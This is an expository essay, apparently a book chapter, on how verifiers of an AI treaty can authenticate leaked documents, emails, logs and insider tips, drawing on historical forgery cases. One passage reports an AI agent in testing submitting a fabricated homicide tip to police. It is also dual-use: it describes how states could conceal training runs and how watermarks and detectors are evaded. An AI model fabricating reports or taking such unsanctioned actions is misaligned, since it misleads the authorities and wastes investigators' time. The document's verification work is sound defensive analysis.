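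In a June 17 memo, CIA analysts told Tenet that without the forged papers they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. They did not send the memo outside the agency. A year later the Senate committee complained that neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction for the other agencies. An official who had read only the recall notice would have known that three reports were unreliable, but not that the CIA had abandoned the conclusion it had drawn from them.

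### Asking for the originals

Suppose a government tells an AI verifier it has an internal company memo ordering staff to hide the training run in the two halls, and offers a summary. The verifier should insist on a copy of the memo in the original language, with any attachments, and an account of how the government obtained it. A summary would leave out the letterhead and signature, and a translation might correct mistakes that could reveal a forgery. Attachments matter because the most obviously absurd of the Niger papers had nothing to do with uranium. A treaty could require a state that accuses another of a violation to produce its documents within, say, a week.

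The verifier can then repeat Baute's checks in an afternoon. It can find out whether the manager who signed the memo held that job on that date, whether the company used that name for the site, and whether the rule the memo cites was in force.

Baute's checks will only catch a careless forger, though. Whoever made the Niger papers could have avoided every error of content by using the same public sources he did. The letterheads and signatures would have been harder to fake, but someone inside an embassy or a company can supply a genuine letter to copy. A memo that passes these checks may still be a forgery, so the verifier would need to examine the file itself with modern forensic methods.

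If the memo fails the checks, the verifier should reject it without declaring the company innocent, since the company could have planted a crude forgery itself to discredit true reports. ElBaradei likewise called the specific allegations unfounded but promised to follow up any new evidence that Iraq was trying to import nuclear material.

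## Authenticating leaked company documents and emails

Suppose the engineer gives the verifier an email in which a manager tells staff to hide the training run in the two halls. A memo is attached, and she also has a log from the cluster. Unlike the Niger papers, all three agree with public records.

### The order of the checks

The verifier first has to preserve the files exactly as they arrived. It makes working copies, locks the originals away and computes a cryptographic hash of each original. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters whatever the file's length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the verifier lodges the hash with a neutral party that day, it can later prove that it has not altered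 the file since, but the hash can't show whether someone forged or altered the file before it arrived.

To establish provenance, the engineer should next explain where she found each file, who else handled it, and whether she opened and saved it again. Someone could have altered a file during a gap in this history, though a gap doesn't prove forgery.

The verifier then looks at the metadata, the information that software stores with a document, such as the author's name, the time of the last edit and the version of the program. If the manager supposedly wrote the memo in March but the file comes from a program released in May, the mismatch needs an explanation, though the engineer may just have saved a new copy. Metadata that looks right is weak evidence that a document is authentic, because anyone can edit it. Missing metadata is also weak evidence of forgery, because a frightened employee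 may have photographed a screen. Metadata can also identify the employee, and so can small differences in wording if the company gives each employee a different copy. The verifier should therefore not show the file to the company.

After that, it compares the memo with papers it knows are genuine, which should be plentiful because the company will have been writing to it about compliance. It checks the facts against outside records, as Baute did, and only then questions the people named in the memo, because questions could alert the employer. If one of the recipients visits the verifier's building, an interviewer can ask what instructions staff received about the halls in March, without mentioning a memo. A confirmation is strong evidence if it adds correct details missing from the memo, while a denial from someone who fears prison is weak evidence.

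### The Killian memos

Comparing documents takes care, as CBS found in 2004. On September 8, *60 Minutes Wednesday* showed four memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos were supposedly written in the early 1970s and kept in the files of his commander, Jerry Killian. Critics doubted that a typewriter of the time could have produced the small raised "th" after a number in one memo. CBS responded on September 10 by pointing to a "th" in an official Guard document from 1968.

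Peter Tytell, a document examiner who specialised in typewriters, was watching and saw within seconds that the two differed. The 1968 "th" had a line under it and sat level with the number, while the one in the memo was raised and had no line. He later explained his analysis to a panel CBS had appointed, and the panel summarised it in *Panel Observations Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*.

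Tytell first ruled out most typewriters of the period because the letters in the memos varied in width. He compared the memos with the remaining typefaces, including 18 from IBM, and found no match. The closest belonged to the IBM Selectric Composer, an expensive machine used mostly by printers, but its capital M and W were too narrow and it had no raised "th" as standard. The memos resembled Times New Roman, which was available only on typesetting and other large machines until the 1980s. Tytell concluded that someone had made them on a computer.

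The panel found Tytell's analysis persuasive but could not be certain that he had considered every typeface. Tytell acknowledged that the comparison was partly subjective because repeated copying had degraded the letters. Still, several features supported his conclusion, while CBS's own comparison had shown only that both documents contained a "th".

According to CBS News, the panel found that CBS became more rigid in its defence after serious questions arose, and made almost no attempt to find out whether they had merit. On September 10, the president of CBS News ordered a review of the document examiners' opinions, but nobody carried it out at the time. MediaPost's *Four Heads Roll At CBS* reports that the network then gave a new executive the job of reviewing authentication and chain of custody. A verifier should similarly appoint a second examiner who took no part in the first judgment.

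A training log can contain the same kind of anachronism as the memos. A log dated March, for example, should not include a warning message that developers added to the software in June.

### How a mail server signs an email

Many emails carry a signature that is much harder to fake than a typeface. The system is called DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, and mail providers adopted it to stop spammers from posing as other senders. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the standard, which works like this:

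1. The company creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domain names.
2. When an employee sends an email, the server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments.
3. The server computes another hash from that result and a list of header lines, such as the sender, date and subject. It signs this hash with the private key and adds the signature to the email's headers, which readers rarely see.
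4. The signature comes with the company's domain name and a "selector", a label for the public key that the recipient needs.
5. The recipient's server fetches that key, computes the hashes again and checks them against the signature.

In a small example of RSA, the usual signing method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the email's hash is 5, the server computes 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 14^3 = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5 again. If somebody has altered the email and its hash is now 6, the check fails. An outsider would need the 7 to forge a signature, and here it is easy to work out because 33 = 3 × 11. A modern key replaces 33 with a number of about 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find its two factors.

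The verifier needs the raw email file, because a printout or screenshot does not contain everything the signature covers. With that file, the check is easy. Errata Security (2020) did it with a free mail program and an add-on.

A valid DKIM signature proves that a server with the domain's private key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. Crocker and his co-authors warn that DKIM is not meant as strong proof of who wrote a message or of what it contains. The signature also covers only what the server was set to sign, which may not include the date or the recipient's name. Some servers sign only the first part of the body so that mailing lists can add a footer, but a forger could add a paragraph there instead. The verifier should check which headers and how much of the body the signature covers.

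### When a valid signature misleads

Anyone who steals the company's private key can sign whatever they like in its name. Attackers can also crack a weak key without stealing it. In 2012 a researcher, Zachary Harris, showed that rented computers could crack Google's short keys within hours, and he forged emails from its founders. Google and other providers then switched to longer keys.

An intruder with the manager's password doesn't need the signing key, because the server will sign the intruder's email like any other. A dishonest administrator could also get a forged email signed. The verifier can look for replies, especially from outside the company. If a chip supplier replied to the manager's email and the supplier's server signed the reply, a forger would have had to break into both companies' email systems.

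Authentication doesn't help if the company signs its own false message. A state that wanted to waste one of the verifier's inspections could have the real manager send an incriminating email from the company's real server. The signature would be valid even though the content was false.

Companies are also supposed to replace their keys regularly, and once an old public key is gone from the directory, a recipient can no longer look it up. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Ok Google* (2020) that people archive old keys, which is how an expert could verify a 2015 Google email in 2020. The selector can sometimes help date an email too. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* gives the example of Gmail's selector 20230601, which shows that the key last changed on June 1, 2023, so an email with that selector and a March 2023 date would be suspicious. The archive's creators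 know of no way to list all of a domain's keys, so they have to learn each selector from an email. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring developers to send the verifier every new public key.

Green would like providers to publish their old private keys too. Anyone could then forge old emails, so thieves could no longer prove that the ones they had stolen were real. *DKIM* (diziet, 2023) announced a tool that replaces keys and publishes the old ones automatically. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green) proposed a new kind of signature for the same purpose.

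Green is probably right about ordinary users, who never asked for permanent proof of everything they write. But an AI developer could publish its private signing key to disown a real email about a secret training run. The verifier can guard against this by checking the signature and lodging the email's hash on the day it arrives. If the company publishes the key a month later, the verifier can still prove that it held the signed email before outsiders could have forged it.

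A missing DKIM signature does not make an internal email suspicious. DKIM requires a server to sign an email only before it leaves the organisation, so a message between two colleagues may never be signed.

### The emails from Hunter Biden's laptop

The largest public test of this method involved a drive that supposedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father became president in 2021. The New York Post had published allegations based on the laptop's contents in October 2020. Some people thought the laptop proved wrongdoing, while others suspected Russian disinformation. The Washington Post got a copy of the data from a conservative political researcher in 2021. It gave the copy to two security experts, Green and Jake Williams, who examined it separately.

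The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that the experts verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%. emptywheel's *What That Report Purportedly Authenticating the Hunter Biden Laptop Really Said* (2022), a critical commentary, stresses that the verified emails were less than a tenth of the 286,000 files on the drive. Those files included photos and chat logs, which DKIM does not cover unless someone emails them.

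The experts could check 17% of the emails, and they could not tell whether the others were real. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but this was only mildly reassuring, because people had handled the drive in ways that destroyed files an examiner would use to detect tampering. The verified emails did not show that the others were real either, since all 22,000 signatures would still have been valid if someone had added a hundred false emails to the drive.

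The newspaper therefore also looked for outside confirmation of individual emails. Swedish government records confirmed some emails about an office Biden had rented, bank documents obtained by Senate investigators supported others, and some recipients confirmed the emails they had received. A verifier with a large leak should likewise concentrate on the few files that the allegation depends on.

### Genuine leaks with false passages

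Mixing false material into a real leak is a known technique. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) describes how hackers tricked David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government, into entering his password on a fake Google page on October 7, 2016. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published several of his documents. Most showed no sign of alteration, but there were signs of it in a report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

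Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, obtained the original from Satter and compared it with the published version. The original listed 14 articles, and the published version listed 24. Most of the ten additions concerned corruption around Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The forgers had also deleted references to Radio Liberty, which made one broadcaster's project look like a secret campaign to pay Russian journalists. Russian state media reported it as a CIA plot.

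Checking the facts might not have exposed this forgery, because almost all the added articles were real. The false part was the claim that Satter's project had paid for them. CyberBerkut had also posted the report as screenshots, without metadata or anything else an outsider could test.

The group had done much the same in 2015 to papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. Another website later published unaltered copies, and *Foreign Policy* magazine spotted the differences. The forgers had added Navalny's foundation to a budget but put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date. In another document, they had changed "news site" to "news sites" without removing the "an" before it.

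The evidence is stronger in this second case because the foundations' originals matched a copy that somebody else had leaked, whereas Satter himself supplied the original that cleared him. There is no reason to doubt Satter's original, but an AI company accused of a violation might supply a doctored one. If the engineer's memo came attached to a signed email, the verifier has an even better test, because the signature covers the attachment and would fail if anyone had added a sentence. The verifier should therefore ask her for the whole email, not only the memo.

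### Logs, schedules, code and invoices

Most of an AI company's useful records lack such a signature because they are not emails, but they have to be consistent with one another and with the physical world.

| Record | How to test it | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | Redo its arithmetic, and match its interruptions to known power failures | A forger who knows the field can make the numbers agree |
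| Job schedule | Compare it with other teams' waiting times | It shows what someone booked, which may not be what ran |
| Code commits (saved changes to a program) | Find the same commits in a copy on another machine | Users can enter any author and date they like |
| Chip invoice | Ask the supplier, shipper or bank for its own record | It doesn't show where the chips are now or what they compute |

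Simple arithmetic can check whether a training log is plausible. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text) it learns from. Suppose the engineer's log describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Two thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 12 days. If the logged run took only five days, each chip would have had to work almost two and a half times as fast, so the log is probably wrong. A log that passes this check could still be forged, especially now that AI can help a forger get such details right.

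Leaked code often comes with a Git history, which has a built-in safeguard against tampering. In Git, the system most programmers use, each commit has a hash that depends on its content and on the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. If an outside contractor has a recent commit with the same hash as one in the leaked copy, the history up to that commit is the one the company had. Without a second copy, the hashes prove little, since a forger can invent an entire history in an afternoon.

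### Hashes deposited in advance

A treaty could provide a record to check each log against without revealing the log's contents. It could require each developer to record what its declared chips are doing and, at the end of every day, send the verifier a hash of each minute's log. Each log would produce 1,440 hashes a day, or about 46 kilobytes. The verifier could not work backwards from a hash to the log, but it might guess a short, predictable entry and test the guess, so the developer should include a random number in every minute's log before hashing it.

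The engineer then brings a log of one hour on the evening of March 3. The verifier hashes each of its 60 minutes and compares the hashes with the company's deposits. If all 60 match, the company had exactly this log by the end of that day, and neither the engineer nor a foreign intelligence service could have made it up later. If 58 match, the verifier knows which two minutes someone may have altered and can still rely on the rest. The engineer has to bring an exact copy, though, because saving the file in another format could change every hash.

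A match does not prove that the log is true, because the company could have deposited the hash of a false log, just as it could sign a false email. The company would have little reason to incriminate itself, except to lure the verifier into a wasted inspection.

If a leaked log matches none of the deposited hashes, the verifier learns very little about whether there is a hidden project. A company that conceals chips will not deposit hashes of the work it does on them, and one that conceals a run on declared chips can deposit hashes of a harmless fake log. Suppose a forged log never matches, and a genuine log from a hidden project fails to match 95% of the time. A verifier who thought the log had a 50% chance of being genuine should then lower that to about 49%.

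At a declared site like the engineer's, the verifier can do more, because the company must have deposited something for that hour. The verifier can ask for the company's logs for that evening and a dozen others chosen at random, so that the request does not point to her. If the company cannot produce files that match its deposits, it has broken the rule on records, whether or not her log is real. If it produces matching logs that show ordinary work for customers, either her log is false or the company was already falsifying its records on March 3. The company could not have known then which hour she would report, so it would have had to falsify every hour of the run.

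## Handling evidence that generative AI could have made

Deposited hashes would let a verifier check a training log, but an insider may bring other evidence, such as a staff badge, a recording of a meeting or a technical report. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, now lets anyone fake all of these cheaply. It also helps forgers avoid careless mistakes like those in the Niger papers. A language model can check every date and title against public records before the forger sends anything, and can keep a memo, an email thread and a log consistent with one another.

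The earlier model of planting left out the cost of making the false report. If that cost is *c*, planting pays when

*qG* > *dL* + *c*

In the first example, the planter came out 1 ahead. A forgery that cost 2 would have wiped out that gain, but one that costs 0.1 barely reduces it, so the planter can afford to send several. Intelligence services could always pay for good forgeries, so the lower cost matters more for lone fabricators and for companies that want a competitor investigated.

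### The food-delivery whistleblower

In early January 2026 a new Reddit account posted a confession, supposedly by a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company. The post alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster and gave each driver a secret "desperation score". Drivers who accepted bad orders without hesitation supposedly stopped seeing well-paid ones. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, journalist Casey Newton's account of investigating the post, reports that it received 86,000 upvotes and that a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility.

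People believed the post partly because delivery companies had done similar things. DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had used a secret tool called Greyball to evade regulators. Iraq's real history of germ weapons had made Curveball believable in the same way.

Newton contacted the poster and asked for proof of identity. The poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge and, the next morning, an 18-page paper about the system behind the score, marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled Newton at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He points out that in the past, its length alone would have made it credible, since few people would write 18 technical pages to trick a reporter.

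A reader without technical knowledge could have noticed that the paper supported every allegation in the post, including those unrelated to the score, and that it ended by proposing to listen through drivers' phones for crying. Real technical papers usually stick to one subject. A forger who asks an AI model for proof of a story is likely to get proof of all of it, though a more careful forger would leave some allegations unsupported.

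Newton had more success investigating the source. He asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the paper, but the source had nobody to suggest. Newton then uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect a hidden watermark in images made with Google's tools. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the paper and found mistakes in it. He explained that companies report their experiments in narrow documents and don't write down sinister plans.

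Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A frightened employee might refuse to give a name or involve a colleague, and might even fake a badge to avoid showing a real one. Together, the signs are strong evidence of a hoax. An AI verifier that receives a technical document should show it early to someone who has done that kind of work, because an expert's reading doesn't depend on which software the forger used.

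### AI detectors

AI-text detectors gave conflicting results for the Reddit post. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* reports that The Verge ran the 586-word post through several free detectors. Most labelled it as probably AI-written, but two classified it as human.

Detectors of AI-written text vary widely in quality. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial products and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives, while the open-source detector did much worse. Older detectors were also unfair to non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of these speakers' English essays as AI-generated. This matters for insider reports because an engineer writing to an international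 verifier may well be a non-native speaker.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't show that an allegation is dishonest, because an honest engineer might use AI to translate her account or to disguise her style so that her employer can't recognise it. The verifier should worry more if AI produced a supposed record, such as a company memo from before the dispute. Even then, the manager may have used AI to write the real memo.

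Detectors for images, audio and video are less reliable. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested them on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. Open-source detectors performed 45% worse on images, 48% worse on audio and 50% worse on video than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Detectors learn from existing fakes, so they tend to do worse on output from newer generators. A verifier would have to keep testing its detectors on fresh fakes and on genuine photos from data centres, rather than rely on the manufacturer's accuracy figures.

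### Watermarks and signed photos

The watermark that exposed the badge is called SynthID. Google's image tools add a pattern to the pixels that people can't see but Google's software can recognise. Finding it is good evidence that the image passed through one of those tools, but it does not prove that the whole image is false, because someone could have edited a real photo with them. The Reddit source had offered a badge with the name blurred out, and an honest employee might have used AI to blur it, so Newton was right to follow up with questions.

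Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose 30% of fake badge photos carry a detectable watermark and genuine photos never do. A photo that had a 50% chance of being fake still has a 41% chance after the test finds nothing. That calculation assumes the forger chose a tool at random. A forger who knows about watermarks will choose a tool that doesn't add them, and then the lack of a watermark is no evidence that the photo is genuine. Watermarks can also be removed. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a removal method that works without knowing how the watermark was made, and that reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme tested to 43%.

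Another approach is to mark genuine photos instead of fake ones. C2PA, a standard developed by a group of technology and media companies, lets a camera sign photos as it takes them, much as a mail server signs an email. Editing software can then add a signed record of each change. With the original file, a verifier can check which type of device took the photo and whether anyone has altered it since.

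A camera's signature on a photo doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone can print a forged memo and photograph it with a signing camera. The cameras can also have flaws. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its new signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture from another source. Signed records also often disappear before a file reaches the verifier. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

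Most insiders' photos will probably have no signature, either because their phones don't add one or because a messaging app has removed it. The verifier shouldn't count a missing signature against them. If a photo has a signed record, the verifier should withhold it from the inspected state, like any other metadata.

### Voices, video calls and meetings

A recording of a meeting where a manager orders staff to hide a training run is weaker evidence now that AI can clone voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. A colleague who says the recording sounds like the manager therefore adds little. It is more useful to ask people who attended the meeting what happened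 there.

Video calls are no longer a safe way to confirm identity. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting in which all the other participants were fake. A year later, a researcher at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, took only 70 minutes to create a false face that worked in live video, using an ordinary graphics card and with no experience of faking video. Unit 42 suggested asking callers to pass a hand in front of their face or turn their head quickly, which could make the fake glitch. Better software will probably defeat these tests, if it hasn't already.

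Meeting the insider in person removes the risk of a fake face. It also makes it much harder for her to get answers from an AI model during the interview, which she could do on a video call by using a second screen. The secure building that Baker and colleagues proposed would suit both purposes. If she can't travel, a trusted lawyer or a diplomat could meet her and check her face against her identity papers. A real person can lie, so the verifier still has to test her account.

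### A false tip from an AI agent

An AI can fabricate a report without any person intending to deceive. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a tip form.

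Anthropic's Claude model told Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked them to get in touch. But the page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

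The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the filter detected something suspicious or would also discard vague tips from real witnesses. Anthropic found the incident on September 28, ten weeks after it happened, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

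Nobody stood to gain from this tip, so asking who would benefit would not have helped. An investigator could have exposed it by asking what description the witness meant. An AI verifier should expect similar accidents, because AI agents now use websites on their own and could submit a treaty body's online reporting form. The treaty could require developers to search their agents' records for submissions to the verifier and report any within days, since only the developer could find most of them quickly.

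### Too many reports

One false tip wastes a few minutes, but thousands could bury the true ones, and a couple of people can send that many. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial crime, received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, or about 16 a day each, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

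The two heavy filers also distorted the statistics. The SEC's total rose from 12,322 tips in 2022 to 18,354 in 2023 and 24,980 in 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Another firm, Carlton Fields, calculated that without the two filers there were about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, so they accounted for almost all of the apparent growth between those years. In 2025 everyone else sent about 15,000, a real increase of more than a third. The SEC has not blamed AI for the increase or for the two filers' output. Two determined people may be able to file that many tips without AI, but with AI they could also make every tip look different.

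The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five people in 2025. A state that floods an AI verifier with reports would not care about the reward, so this penalty would not deter it.

The curl project has had more direct experience with AI-written reports. A small team maintains curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. The project used to pay people who found security flaws. In 2025 fewer than 5% of reports were real, down from more than 15% in earlier years, and many of the bad ones were AI-written. Curl closed the reward scheme on February 1, 2026, as its founder explains in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg 2026).

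The junk then largely stopped, but the reports kept coming. According to a summary of Stenberg's post, nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance by spring, and the share that were correct had returned to about 15–16%. In May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg describing the reports as detailed, long and much better than before, and the workload as heavier than any he had known.

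The rewards ended at about the same time as AI models got better, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. But the figures are a strong argument against rejecting reports because AI helped write them. Had curl done that in the spring of 2026, it would have discarded nearly all the real flaws. Curl's maintainers can run the program to see whether a flaw exists, but a treaty verifier can't rerun a secret training run, so each plausible report will take longer to check.

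### Sorting reports without losing true ones

The verifier needs a low-effort way to decide which reports to read closely first. Every method misses some true reports, though some miss many more than others.

| Method | False reports it removes | True reports it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reject AI-written text | Those from careless senders | Those from insiders who used AI to translate or to hide their style |
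| Require a name | Those from people who don't want to identify themselves | Those from frightened insiders |
| Charge a refundable deposit | Mass filings | Those from insiders who can't pay without leaving a bank record |
| Group similar reports and limit how many each sender can file | Repeats | A second witness, if the verifier mistakes her report for a copy |
| Ask a question about the site | Those from outsiders, including AI agents | Those from insiders who can't receive replies or don't know the answer |

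The last method looks best. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier gets 1,000 reports a month, of which ten are true, and asks each sender a question like the one about the power failure on March 3. If nine of the ten honest insiders answer correctly, and so do 2% of the other 990 senders, the verifier has about 29 reports left to investigate, nine of them true. A rival with its own source at the site would pass easily, but a question like this would stop mass filings by outsiders, however well AI had written them.

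Grouping similar reports is also worthwhile if someone reads at least one from each group. Requiring names and deposits is harder to justify, because it would deter the people with the most to fear, and an intelligence service can easily supply both. Reports that fail the question should be read last, not discarded, since an honest engineer may have been on holiday when the power failed.

The verifier can find out what its sorting misses by regularly investigating a random sample of the reports it set aside. It would need a large sample. If it has set aside 10,000 reports, investigates 300 and finds none to be true, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pile is true, which could still be almost 100 reports. But a single true report in the sample would be a clear warning that the sorting is too strict.

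### When an accused state blames AI

Once everybody knows that AI can produce a convincing memo, a state with something to hide can dismiss a genuine one as AI-made, even if it had no part in making any fakes. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Tesla's lawyers tried this in 2023, when they argued in a case about a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk on the safety of its cars might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling, because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public.

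*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals, then read responses the researchers had invented for the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The false claims worked when the evidence was text but largely failed when it was video.

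The results are worrying for an AI verifier, because most of its evidence would be text, such as emails, logs and memos. Video may also offer less protection now, since the experiments took place before realistic AI video became cheap and common. However, the participants were members of the public judging politicians, and trained analysts with time to examine a file should be harder to fool. But the governments that vote on what to do may be easier to persuade, especially if they prefer not to act.

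Detectors could make these denials more convincing. Suppose the accused company runs a genuine memo through ten detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of human writing. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag the memo, and the company can publish that result and leave out the rest. The parties should therefore agree in advance which tests to use and require anyone who cites a result to disclose all of them.

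A state that calls evidence AI-made should have to say which parts are false and produce records that would show this. If it claims that AI wrote the memo about the two halls, it can hand over the manager's correspondence from that week, along with several other managers' correspondence to protect the engineer. An innocent company can't prove that a memo never existed, so the treaty would have to specify which records developers must keep. If the memo came with a signed email or matches a hash that the company deposited, the state would have to explain how an outsider's AI could have produced the signature or the match.

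## Testing the allegation against independent evidence

The verifier got the badge, memo and recording from the engineer, so examining them more closely still means relying on her. The best way to find independent corroboration is to work out what else must be true if the company is training a new model in the two halls, and where evidence of it would appear.

A useful prediction would probably fail if the story were false. "The halls use a lot of electricity" is a poor one, because any busy data centre does. A better one is that power use in both halls drops sharply when a chip fails. Such drops are common in training but rare when the chips are serving customers.

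The prediction should also be about something the insider could not have known or arranged. The parts of Curveball's story that checked out, such as the seed project, were only background facts that would have been true with or without a violation. The verifier should look for consequences of the violation itself.

Before checking the evidence, the verifier should write down which results would count against the allegation. Otherwise it can explain away each failed check as concealment, as the CIA's analysts did with the wall at Djerf al Nadaf. States do hide things, but concealment has consequences that the verifier can check too. For example, if the company buried a power cable to keep it out of satellite images, the verifier can look for evidence that someone dug a trench.

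### An undeclared cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose an electrician tells the verifier that he helped install 20,000 H100 chips in a former warehouse and that the state has never declared them. He gives the address. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips could pass 10^24 operations in about 35 hours.

The verifier can start with electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server's other parts and the network brings the total to perhaps 1.3 kilowatts. Cooling and electrical losses might add 20%. The site would then need

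20,000 × 1.3 kW × 1.2 ≈ 31 megawatts

when running flat out, about as much as 26,000 American homes. The assumptions matter. With very efficient cooling and chips running below full power, the site might need only 20 megawatts, and with newer, hungrier chips it might need 40. But if the warehouse has a 5-megawatt connection and no generators, it could run only about 3,200 H100s, and the electrician's story is wrong or greatly exaggerated.

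The computers use about 26 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat would take about 18 large cooling units of 1.5 megawatts each, plus spares. Cooling the site by evaporating water instead would take around 900 tonnes of water a day.

With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the operator would have needed 2,500 servers in 625 racks. At 20 racks a lorry, delivering them would have taken 32 lorryloads, after earlier deliveries of transformers and cooling equipment. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $500 million.

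The finished site might employ only a few dozen technicians and guards, but they would be busy. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 20,000 chips would have nine or ten interruptions a day.

The site's external network links are a weaker test. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 60 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit business line could deliver in 13 hours or someone could bring on disks in a car. The site would need much faster links only if the state had split the training run between several sites.

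| Prediction | Where to look | Innocent use that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 megawatts of electricity | Satellite images of power lines and substations, utility data | A bitcoin mine, an ordinary data centre or a factory |
| About 26 megawatts of heat | Thermal images, satellite images of cooling units | A bitcoin mine or an ordinary data centre |
| 32 lorryloads of racks | Frequent satellite images, customs and haulage records | Any large computer installation |
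| 20,000 chips bought for about $500 million | Records of chipmakers, resellers and banks | Chips bought for a declared site |
| Technicians on every shift | Interviews with staff and contractors | Any large data centre |
| A very fast network between the chips | Suppliers' records, interviews with installers | A supercomputer for weather forecasting |
| Power use that drops all at once | Meter readings taken every second or so | A large scientific simulation |

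Satellite images can refute the electrician's story but do little to confirm it. They can show that the warehouse has no substation and no cooling equipment. If it has both, the building could still be a bitcoin mine, which uses specialised chips that cannot train AI models. A fabricator who had once worked at such a mine could give its address, and the power and cooling would match his story. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones, and list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

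Purchase records and detailed power readings are better for distinguishing AI training from Bitcoin mining. Meta reported that its training chips sometimes paused or restarted together, which instantly changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Bitcoin machines work independently, so one failure doesn't stop the rest. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work. Smuggled chips may be missing from the purchase records, and a state-owned utility that supplies the power readings is not independent of the inspected state.

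Thermal images are harder for the state to control. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, took aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were running. Utility data would not include power from generators on the site.

A state that expects these checks could put the chips beside an aluminium smelter that uses 500 megawatts, where another 31 would hardly stand out, or divide them among ten buildings. But the electrician named one warehouse, and the verifier can test that claim without first ruling out every other hiding place in the country.

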